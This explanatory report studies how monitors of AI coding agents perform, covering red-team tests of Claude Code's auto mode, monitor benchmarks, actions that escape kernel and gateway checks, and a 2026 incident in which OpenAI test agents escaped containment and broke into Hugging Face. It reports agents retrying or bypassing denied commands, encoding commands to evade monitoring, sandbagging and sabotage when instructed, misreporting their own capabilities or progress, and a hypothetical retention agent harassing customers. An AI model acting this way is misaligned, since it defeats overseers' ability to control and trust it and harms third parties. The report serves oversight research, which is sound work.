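An attacker can look for the cases a monitor handles badly, so its miss rate on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to how often it misses deliberate attacks. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to search for such cases in auto mode over two weeks. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes three kinds of test: inserting failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, running existing sets of test attacks, and staging dynamic attacks.

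Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, mainly by giving it more information about the repository. Apollo then retested the classifier on those attacks and on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied while making its changes. On the unseen attacks alone, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had also started at 12% on this set, its new miss rate would be about 6% + 0.02 × 88%, or nearly 8%, so most of the improvement would have carried over to new attacks. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a rate for real use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

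Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against both Claude Code and Codex. The testers ran 72 scenarios 10 times each, with attacks meant to steal data, commit fraud or capture passwords. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review on. Auto-review and the sandbox mode that comes with it therefore cut successful attacks by about 70%.

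None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models running auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all attacks even without a monitor (the attacks' average success rate was 0.09%), so the result is little evidence of how well auto mode works. Trajectory Labs also left out the browser safeguards that each company supplies with its products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

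A blocked agent can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of slipping through, an agent that made three attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a monitor that catches a command once will probably catch a close copy, but retrying still raises the agent's chance of success.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often models persist after Auto-review denies a request. Each test began just after the denial, when the agent had been told not to try anything substantially similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited a deliberately poor configuration to bypass Auto-review. GPT-6 Astra did neither in any run. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra wasn't trained on it.

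### OpenAI's watch over its own coding agents

By March 2026, OpenAI was also running a broader monitor than Auto-review on its staff's coding agents, covering 99.9% of their traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

The monitor found agents that had encoded commands in another format to avoid monitoring, or called other copies of themselves to get around a restriction. Some had tried to upload files to the public internet, and a few had tried prompt injection on their users. In one of these cases, after hundreds of repeated requests for the time, the model began answering with instructions to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion.

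OpenAI attributed most of the misbehaviour to agents being too eager to finish their tasks, much as Anthropic does. OpenAI found no real cases of sabotage, scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

These findings show that the monitor catches some failures, but they don't give a miss rate, because nobody has a full list of the failures that occurred. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, plus cases they hadn't reported. This is a weak test, since employees would also miss misconduct that a model hides well. Another concern is that a company's latest model might cover up misconduct by models like itself. OpenAI accepted that it needs to watch for this, and said it reviews each record several times with different monitors, including older models.

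The monitor didn't cover 0.1% of traffic, which came mostly from custom or local set-ups that OpenAI hadn't yet connected. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review shouldn't count as protection against scheming, because a model that hides its intentions can make a harmful request look innocent.

By September, OpenAI had extended this kind of monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. It had also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

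Part of that fall may be an artefact, because the graders identified misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating. Fewer flags could therefore reflect better conduct, less visible reasoning or both. Astra also did better in tests of its actions, including the one on denied requests, which suggests that its conduct did improve. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

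### Benchmarks from outside the two companies

Academic benchmarks let researchers compare many monitors on the same cases, with published answers. They usually contain a much higher proportion of unsafe behaviour than real work does. *ATBench* (2026), for instance, contains 1,000 complete trajectories, about half of them unsafe. It stresses that the benchmark tests whether a monitor can judge a finished record, not how often agents misbehave in use.

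*AgentDoG 1.5*, a paper from a Shanghai laboratory, tests the laboratory's own monitors and several general models on ATBench. It reports the miss rates below, and the false-alarm rates follow from its other figures.

| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories missed | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 23% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 20% | 35% |
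| AgentDoG 1.5, variant also trained to diagnose risks | 24% | 19% |

These false-alarm rates are many times higher than auto mode's 0.4%, partly because ATBench counts a whole trajectory as one case, while Anthropic counted single actions. ATBench's harmless cases are also harder to judge. Many contain a real threat that the agent handled properly, for example by ignoring a planted instruction, and the monitor has to recognise this. Most of the 10,000 calls in Anthropic's sample presumably contained no threat.

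The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of monitor. On an older benchmark called R-Judge, GPT-5.4 missed under 6% of the unsafe trajectories and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed under 5%. The small AgentDoG model came close to both models on R-Judge and ATBench. It had an advantage on ATBench because the laboratory generated its training data with an expanded version of the method used to build that benchmark.

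Monitors are much worse at explaining failures than at detecting them. In *AgentDoG 1.5*'s tests, GPT-5.4 chose the right category of failure for unsafe trajectories 13.5% of the time, and the best AgentDoG model did so 27.5% of the time. AgentDoG was better at identifying the source of the risk, at 75%. A person resolving an alarm should therefore check the monitor's explanation before relying on it.

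Safety filters can do very badly at catching agent failures. On ATBench, Llama Guard 4, which Meta designed to screen messages, missed 69% of the unsafe trajectories, and Qwen3-Guard missed nearly all of them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *TraceSafe*, using a different benchmark with more than 1,000 cases covering 12 kinds of risk. They tested 13 general models and 7 specialised guardrails, and asked for a judgement partway through the task.

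The general models consistently did better. A monitor's score correlated strongly (0.79) with its ability to handle structured data, the format used for tool calls. The score hardly correlated with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. A filter trained on harmful conversation may be bad at reading the record of an agent's work. AgentDoG's results suggest that training on trajectories can make up for this, even in a small model.

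Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy held up as trajectories grew longer, and that detection improved in the later stages, when the monitor had more of the agent's behaviour to judge. Auto mode's steady performance over long sessions fits this pattern, but the human testers showed the opposite.

DreamGuard, the fast monitor that tracks risk through a numerical summary, was less accurate on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. Lin and colleagues trained it and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, where it caught 96.3% of unsafe trajectories and wrongly flagged 3.7% of safe ones. With the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe trajectories and wrongly flagged 10% to 29% of safe ones.

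Competing monitors' scores varied even more between benchmarks. A monitor called TRACES also caught 96.3% on SafetyDrift but only 16.2% on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. PolicyGuard caught 22.2% on SafetyDrift and 85.1% on another security benchmark. The scoring is lenient in one respect, because any intervention before the end of a trajectory counts as a catch, even if the harmful step has already happened.

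Lin and colleagues also ran the monitors live, which is closer to real use. An agent based on GPT-5.1 worked through 100 cases with simulated tools, and each monitor in turn checked its actions before they ran. The safety rate is the share of the 48 unsafe cases that ended safely, and the utility rate is the share of the 52 harmless tasks the agent completed.

| Monitor | Safety rate | Utility rate |
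|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75% (9 of 48) | 94.23% (49 of 52) |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 31.25% (15) | 90.38% (47) |
| GuardAgent | 50.00% (24) | 76.92% (40) |
| TS-Guard | 66.67% (32) | 90.38% (47) |
| DreamGuard | 72.92% (35) | 90.38% (47) |

DreamGuard therefore turned 26 more unsafe cases into safe ones, but 13 of the 48 still went wrong, and two harmless tasks were lost. It beat TS-Guard by three cases, too few to establish which is better. AgentDoG 1.5 may have scored low partly because its makers deployed it to judge complete records rather than each action as it came.

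In *ToolSafe* (2026), the monitor TS-Guard returns its verdict to the agent as feedback, and the agent reconsiders its plan. This reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average. Under prompt injection, the agents also completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks, so a monitor can make agents safer without making them less useful.

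## What do monitors miss when one organisation runs every agent?

Most of the miss rates in the previous section measure how often a monitor examined a dangerous action and misjudged it. An organisation that runs every agent can give its monitors every record and let them stop any action, but some failures still get through. These failures shouldn't be blamed on the boundary between organisations, because removing it wouldn't fix them.

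### Actions that never reach the monitor

An agent can affect the world in ways other than the tool calls its software reports. It can run code that opens its own network connection, leave a process running after a command has returned, or schedule a job for the operating system to run overnight. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes from an agent's decision to its effect and work out which ones a control can check from each of several positions.

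By this analysis, a basic gateway between an agent and its tool servers can be guaranteed to check only one route. The permission system inside the agent's own software checks five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13. Five routes, including the overnight job and the process left running, escape every control outside the kernel.

Their tool, guardscope, tests such predictions. It replays 15 fixed actions through real agent software, without running a model, and compares the control's own log with an independent record from the kernel. In one set-up, the agent's permission system and a Microsoft gateway together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials, took effect without any check.

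ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, did almost the reverse. It checked seven of those eight actions but missed the eighth and all seven tool calls, because a kernel control detects only the events it has been set up to intercept. Together the two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together. They recommend combining controls in this way because adding more controls outside the kernel gives a monitor more detail about the routes it already covers but doesn't cover the missing ones.

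An organisation can also close a route it can't check. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked all network traffic that didn't pass through the gateway, both of the agent's direct connections failed. Their 15 actions cover only 4 of the 15 routes, so their analysis of the other 11 is untested. "Checked" means only that a control had the chance to decide, and it may have decided wrongly.

### Auto mode on 128 ambiguous requests

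Claude Code's auto mode has a gap of this kind by design, because edits to files inside the project skip its classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this gap with 128 requests they wrote so that the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets weren't. The requests were to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out old build files, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

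The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. Combining the overall counts from Machine Heart with the rates in Ji and colleagues shows where the misses occurred.

| Action | Reached the classifier | Skipped it as a file edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Unauthorised, allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
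| Authorised, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Authorised, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |

The agent often edited files directly when the command-line tool it expected was missing. For example, it could edit the file that held a record instead of using a program to delete the record. Auto mode missed the largest share of unauthorised actions, 92.9%, when the agent was clearing out build files.

Even so, unchecked edits account for fewer than half of the misses. The classifier examined 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 (70%). If it had also reviewed the edits and missed the same share, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 81% to about 70%. The larger problem, which Anthropic also found in its own misses, is that the classifier misread what the user had agreed to. It also missed unauthorised actions on a single object more often (94%) than those that affected many (78%), so it seems to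 have responded partly to how sweeping an action looked.

As Ji and colleagues say, their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%, because they deliberately made every request ambiguous. Missing command-line tools may also have made file edits more common than in ordinary work. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a later version of Claude Code in October and found the exemption still in place.

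A clear record of what the user has authorised seems to be the best remedy so far. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) replayed recorded actions from Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, with and without an explicit statement of scope. With the statement, the checkers missed far fewer unauthorised actions in all three products and blocked fewer authorised ones. The test was small, with 24 to 84 unauthorised actions per product.

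Switching to a stronger model helped much less. Misses didn't fall in Codex or Qwen Code, and they fell in Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer at the careful-check stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Telling the checkers more about the target of an action reduced false alarms but not misses overall.

### Things the agent should have done

A monitor that judges each action before it runs has nothing to judge when the failure is an action the agent never took. Suppose an agent needs a secret key to finish a job, uses it properly and then leaves it in a readable file. Every step the agent took was allowed, but it failed to delete the key afterwards.

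Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call such missing steps unfulfilled obligations. They looked at coding runs in which the agent's program worked, and asked a model to explain each security failure. With GLM-5.3 as the agent, 57% of these runs contained an unfulfilled obligation and 30% a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. In one run, the DeepSeek agent added a "Remember me" option to a login page and stopped once its tests passed. It never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login would keep working.

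To test whether monitors notice such gaps, Feng and colleagues built a benchmark of 240 real trajectories from coding and command-line work. Half leave an average of nearly three obligations unmet, and the other half leave none. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the answers, and two experienced software engineers corrected them.

None of the 14 existing models found even half of the unmet obligations. Claude Opus 4.8 found the most, at 49%, but its list was complete and correct in only 9% of the cases with unmet obligations. AgentDoG 1.5, which spotted unsafe trajectories well in the previous section, found fewer than 2%. It was trained to recognise bad actions, and these trajectories may contain none.

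Models also miss more obligations as the work goes on. Together, five of the stronger models found 43% of obligations when the earliest arose within four actions of the end, but 25% when more than 16 actions followed it. A company could record each obligation when it arises, such as when an agent creates a temporary account, rather than rely on a monitor to reconstruct it later, though Feng and colleagues didn't test this.

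ObligationGuard is a small model trained on 40,000 invented trajectories with known omissions. It found 58% of the obligations. It was then tested on 186 coding tasks, where it intervened when the agent first tried to finish and gave the agent a list of what remained to be done.

| Help before finishing | Program works | Program works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| Reminder to recheck safety | 26.9% | 8.1% |
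| List from Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| List from ObligationGuard | 26.9% | 15.1% |

The specific list helped much more than a general reminder. It raised the number of secure programs from 12 to 28, and nearly all of the added programs had already worked but weren't safe. Another 20 working programs stayed unsafe despite the list. A company needs checks during the work to prevent deletions, and a check at the end to find omissions.

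### Monitors that share the agent's mistakes

A company that builds its agent and its monitor on the same model risks having both make the same mistake. Part of this risk comes from how the company asks the monitor to judge an action. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of identical actions, presented either for review in a fresh conversation or as part of the model's own earlier output.

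Models tended to judge an action more leniently when it appeared as their own work. In one setting, they were five times more likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's planted instruction. In another, the monitor's chance of rating working code above broken code fell from 99% to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the cause seems to be where the code appears in the conversation.

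The company can fix this bias with little effort by copying the action into a new conversation and asking for a verdict there. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers can easily overlook the bias because they usually test monitors on actions that another model produced, where it often disappears.

A fresh conversation can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Using a model from another developer is the obvious next step, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much it helps. They had 15 open models from five families judge the same true and false claims, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false one. This depends on how often each model is wrong and how much their errors overlap:

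share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.36, both are wrong on 4% + 5.8% = 9.8% of the false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing both error rates to 15% with ρ still at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%.

When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal states, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal states, shared errors were slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Shared errors varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A company would therefore learn more by testing a particular pair on its own cases than by checking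 that the two models come from different developers.

These models judged fixed statements, not agents' actions. Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's output, so the experiment may understate the problem.

Adding more monitors also helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined nine models from seven families on tasks that mostly involved judging how one sentence relates to another. Because the models tended to fail on the same items, the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. Its accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what nine independent judges would have reached.

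A monitor needs to be accurate on the company's own kind of work. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of up to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their scores on short sessions did not predict the drop. TraceSafe's finding that accuracy does not fall as trajectories get longer may therefore be true of most monitors but not of the one a company has bought.

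A second model's review is also unreliable if that model didn't see all the relevant material. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a system should have to show that the reviewing model received all the material, gave a usable answer and ran on another provider's service. Its pilot covered only 20 pairs of coding tasks and counted the problems reviewers reported, so it doesn't show whether the final software improved.

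### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can produce something harmful even when each agent does its part acceptably. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In a typical team, a project manager split the work among eight coding agents.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases in the test group of 100 would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

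Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a different task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing the model alone.

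Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. They used a model to check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. An agent that noticed a problem was more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The agents stayed within their assigned tasks, which is usually good behaviour, but here it meant no agent took charge of the result.

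They then estimated how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged across the five models. The last column gives the share of the improvement that those three behaviours explain statistically.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with safety document | 15 points | 6% |
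| Team with safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with document and lead | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents. It was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the complete system had to achieve, before dividing up the work. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably worked by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

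Only combining the document and the lead reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. On the news task, the combination brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of that level. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager.

The study didn't put a separate monitor over the teams, but in some setups reviewing agents played a similar role. They had to approve each piece of work before its author could finish, and in some versions they also had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither kind of review reliably closed the gap. A monitor that reads each agent's record separately would probably do no better, because the problem was often that no agent had run a necessary test. An organisation that controls the whole team can give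 one agent the job of running that test and the authority to act on the result.

The same pair of remedies also worked best when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote business proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. In that task, the lead was outside the normal chain of delegation. All the models came from Anthropic, so other developers' models may behave differently. On the two software tasks, greater safety meant achieving less of the business goal, because the researchers had designed the two goals to conflict.

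### Who deals with the flagged cases

Most of these remedies give somebody more to read. ObligationGuard wrongly reported an unmet obligation in about 11% of the trajectories that had none, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 21%. At those rates, a company whose agents completed 1,000 tasks properly in a day would receive 108 false reports from ObligationGuard or 208 from Claude Opus 4.8. The amount of work to check is also growing. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests.

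If every flag goes to a person, the company again faces what Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation, which monitors were supposed to relieve. Sending flags to the agent first can reduce the load. Feng and colleagues did this with their lists of unmet obligations, and Codex does it with denied requests. This suits honest mistakes and omissions, where the agent has no reason to resist the correction. It handles suspected sabotage poorly because it tells the agent what the monitor noticed.

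Reviewers who see only flagged cases also learn nothing about what the monitors approved by mistake. Attackers and misbehaving agents can deceive a monitor into raising no flag. Reviewers should therefore check some approved actions too, and Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to choose which ones. They took claims that two models had both accepted and trained a classifier to rank them by how likely they were to be false. On a set of simple factual statements, checking the top 10% of the ranking uncovered 78% of the shared errors.

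The ranking did much worse on unfamiliar material. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kind of data used to train it and about 0.65 on other kinds. A company using this method would first need people to label many of its own agents' approved actions.

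## What can a monitor no longer see or stop when the other agent belongs to someone else?

A company can run all the checks described so far on its own agent. When that agent deals with another company's agent, the monitor can also read the messages that arrive. But only the company that runs the other agent can see its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and permissions. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, decides whether a command is authorised by comparing it with what the user asked for. A supplier can't make that comparison for a buyer's agent, because it has no record of what the buyer asked the agent to do.

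### Claims that only the other side can check

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs of AI agents across 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiations. Each agent had its own sealed environment, with private documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by sending messages.

No agent in these runs checked another agent's factual claim against a source, although some repeated a calculation. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, but it could have fetched pages with a script. Other agents tend to accept a false report like this and stop trying.

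An agent working on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as "not provided", though it had never contacted the agent that held the report. Shekkizhar and colleagues could tell this was a mistake because they had the logs from both sides. They point out that an outsider without those logs can't distinguish such a mistake from a deliberate lie.

These were working agents, and a dedicated monitor told to check every claim might do better. Even so, it could check claims only against information it can access. It could open a public web page that the other agent cites, but it couldn't search a supplier's warehouse system to confirm that the goods are in stock.

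A request can also misstate the authority behind it. In the same runs, agents that passed on part of a task often dropped or changed its limits, such as a price ceiling or a requirement for approval. The agent that receives the altered request cannot look up the original.

The problem grows when work passes through several companies. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers a chain in which agent A gives a task to agent B, which hands part of it to agent C. A often can't monitor C directly, so it monitors how well B monitors C. A then has to trust B's checks, and the paper suggests that a third party could certify them.

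Even an accurate message can mislead if the two companies use a word differently. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things on each side, even if both use the same message format. A buyer might use "authorised" to mean that a manager has approved this purchase, while the supplier takes it to mean only that the agent's account may place orders. One company might treat an "order" as a binding commitment and the other as a request to reserve stock. Each monitor applies its own company's definitions, so neither detects the mismatch.

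The two sides' records can also disagree. In some of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, agents had to agree on which computer to isolate after a security breach. Some agents named the right machine in their written account but entered a decoy in the field specifying which one to isolate. Agents that succeeded read the terms back to each other before filing.

### What a company can still stop

A company can block its own agent, reject an incoming message, end the dealings or revoke any access it has granted. It can't stop the other company's agent from acting elsewhere or reverse what that agent has already done on its owner's systems. Once its own agent has sent a customer's records to the other company, it also has no technical control over how that company's agents use them.

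A company may achieve little by blocking its own agent when an attack spreads between agents. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts. Such instructions can tell an agent to pass the attack on to others. A company might notice an odd request from its own agent and shut that agent down, but other companies' agents could keep spreading the instructions.

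### The server purchase, step by step

In Reid and colleagues' server-purchase example, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit during a negotiation, and the agent closes a deal above the new limit. They don't give the final price, so the table below assumes $15,000. It also assumes each company monitors its own agent.

| Event | Buyer's monitor | Supplier's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The buying agent checks its limit, which is $20,000 | Reads the result in the agent's trajectory | Has no access to it |
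| The agents negotiate for several days | Reads the offers | Reads the same offers |
| The buyer cuts the limit to $10,000 | Detects the change only if it has access to the permissions system | Has no access to it |
| The buying agent accepts a price of $15,000 | Can block the deal if it looks up the current limit | Finds an ordinary order that complies with the supplier's policy |
| The supplier begins to fill the order | Can report the mistake but can't cancel the order | Has no reason to intervene |

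A monitor that relied on the trajectory alone would have approved the purchase even if it read every line correctly, because the only limit in the trajectory was $20,000. The buyer could have fixed this on its own, so the organisational boundary didn't cause the mistake.

The boundary did remove a second chance to catch it. The supplier's monitor could have held the order and asked the buying agent to confirm its authority, but the agent would probably have said yes based on its old check. Only the buyer's permissions system could have given a reliable answer, and the buyer has a good reason to keep the supplier out of that system during a negotiation, because a supplier that knows the buyer's limit knows how much it can ask for.

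The boundary also makes the purchase hard to undo. If both agents had belonged to one company, that company could have cancelled the order. But by the time anyone notices the mistake, the supplier may already have shipped the servers, set stock aside or hired subcontractors. The supplier acted in good faith on an accepted offer, so cancelling would shift the cost of the buyer's mistake onto it.

The marketplace's dispute process would then have to decide who bears the loss. The supplier's log shows that the buyer's agent accepted the price, while the buyer's log shows that the limit had already changed. Someone has to compare the two logs, but neither company can verify the other's, and both can argue that they did nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the marketplace's terms settle in advance how to resolve such claims. Even then, resolving a claim takes people much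 longer than the seconds in which two agents can close a deal.

### Could two perfect monitors still permit harm?

Better monitoring would have prevented the server purchase. Hyland-Wood and colleagues make a more general argument that would hold even if monitors never made mistakes. It can be set out in four steps:

1. An own-side monitor enforces the policy of the company that runs it.
2. Companies that deal with each other have different interests.
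3. A company's policy can therefore allow actions that benefit the company and harm someone else.
4. A perfect monitor will let such actions through. The other side's monitor will too, if it has no access to the action or if the action breaks none of its own company's rules.

The first step is true almost by definition, although laws and contracts can dictate part of a company's policy. The second is obvious in a negotiation over price, where the supplier loses every dollar the buyer saves, but less obvious when companies are working on something together.

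*Worse Together* (2026) gives some indirect evidence about joint work. In four simulated environments, groups of users often got worse results when each user had their own agent than when one coordinator served them all. But the reasons included unfinished work and requests that never reached an agent, so the result doesn't show that conflicting interests caused the gap.

Another of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios illustrates the third step. One agent has a private memo telling it to cover up the cause of a security incident, and another agent holds the only evidence. If the first agent's owner ran a perfect monitor that enforced the memo, the monitor would intervene when the agent told the truth.

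An agent can harm people even if its owner doesn't intend it to. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent whose job is to keep customers from cancelling a service. It discovers that making people feel guilty works well, and its messages escalate into harassment. A monitor that checks only for leaked data and unauthorised discounts would approve every message. The customers don't own the agent, and most have no monitor of their own.

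The argument shows that two perfect monitors can permit harm, but not how often they would. That depends on how far companies write other people's interests into their policies. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents and found that many acknowledged effects on outsiders, such as customers or external services. The documents usually described no procedure for telling outsiders about a problem or letting them contest a decision. Companies may have unpublished internal procedures, but outsiders can't rely on ones they don't know about.

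### Do reputation, contracts and liability solve the problem?

One objection is that companies already have reasons to treat each other well. A supplier that cheats its customers loses business and may have to pay damages, so it has an interest in configuring its monitor to protect them too. This weakens the second step of the argument. Trade between human employees of different companies relies largely on these incentives, and nobody expects a buyer to supervise the supplier's sales staff.

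How well this works for agents depends on whether the injured company can prove what happened. Suppose a selling agent earns its owner an extra $2,000 by overstating what a server can do, and the owner would have to pay $10,000 if the buyer proved it. If buyers can prove 1 case in 10, the owner pays an average of $1,000 per case, so the deception is profitable. It loses money only if buyers can prove more than 1 case in 5. Hyland-Wood and colleagues agree that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the companies that run agents, but stress that these institutions need evidence. Losing access to the other side's logs makes that evidence harder to get.

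Reputation has a similar weakness. It works only if an agent's past conduct can be traced to it, and Reid and colleagues note that an agent with a bad record could return under a new identity. They also describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent behaves well until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile. Customers with a contract can at least claim under it, but people outside the deal cannot, and they may never learn that an agent was involved.

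An agent can also deal unfairly even when its company has good incentives. The company may sincerely promise to deal fairly while its agent, trying to get the best price, bluffs or claims to have finished work that it hasn't. Reid and colleagues point out that the company may not know about this. Liability gives the company a reason to improve its monitor, but the other side still depends on how well that monitor works.

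The reply is therefore strongest when companies deal with each other repeatedly, know each other's identities and keep good records. It is much weaker for a single transaction with an unknown agent. In both cases, a company cannot check for itself that the other side's monitor protects it.

### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had turned off some of their usual safeguards. It meant to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got out and searched for the answers to their test.

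The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team notices that an agent is exchanging messages with other agents and that there has been forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the cyberattack test, and they let it continue | |
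| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down | |
| 7 July | Cyberattack tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Is unaware of the break-in | Agents break into parts of its live systems |
| 16 July | | Announces that it has detected and contained the attack, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
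| 19 July | Receives a new alert about activity on its own systems | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored | Confirms that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack |

The two companies took nine days from the start of the break-in to establish that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement, on 21 July, that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two teams made contact. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

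The monitor described earlier, which OpenAI had been running on its staff's coding agents since at least March, might not have caught this. OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research tests. It has since extended the monitoring, and says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

That may be true, but the company responsible is judging in hindsight. An extra alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and OpenAI's earlier alerts had also reached people. In June, staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, and in July the tests resumed two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must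 pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

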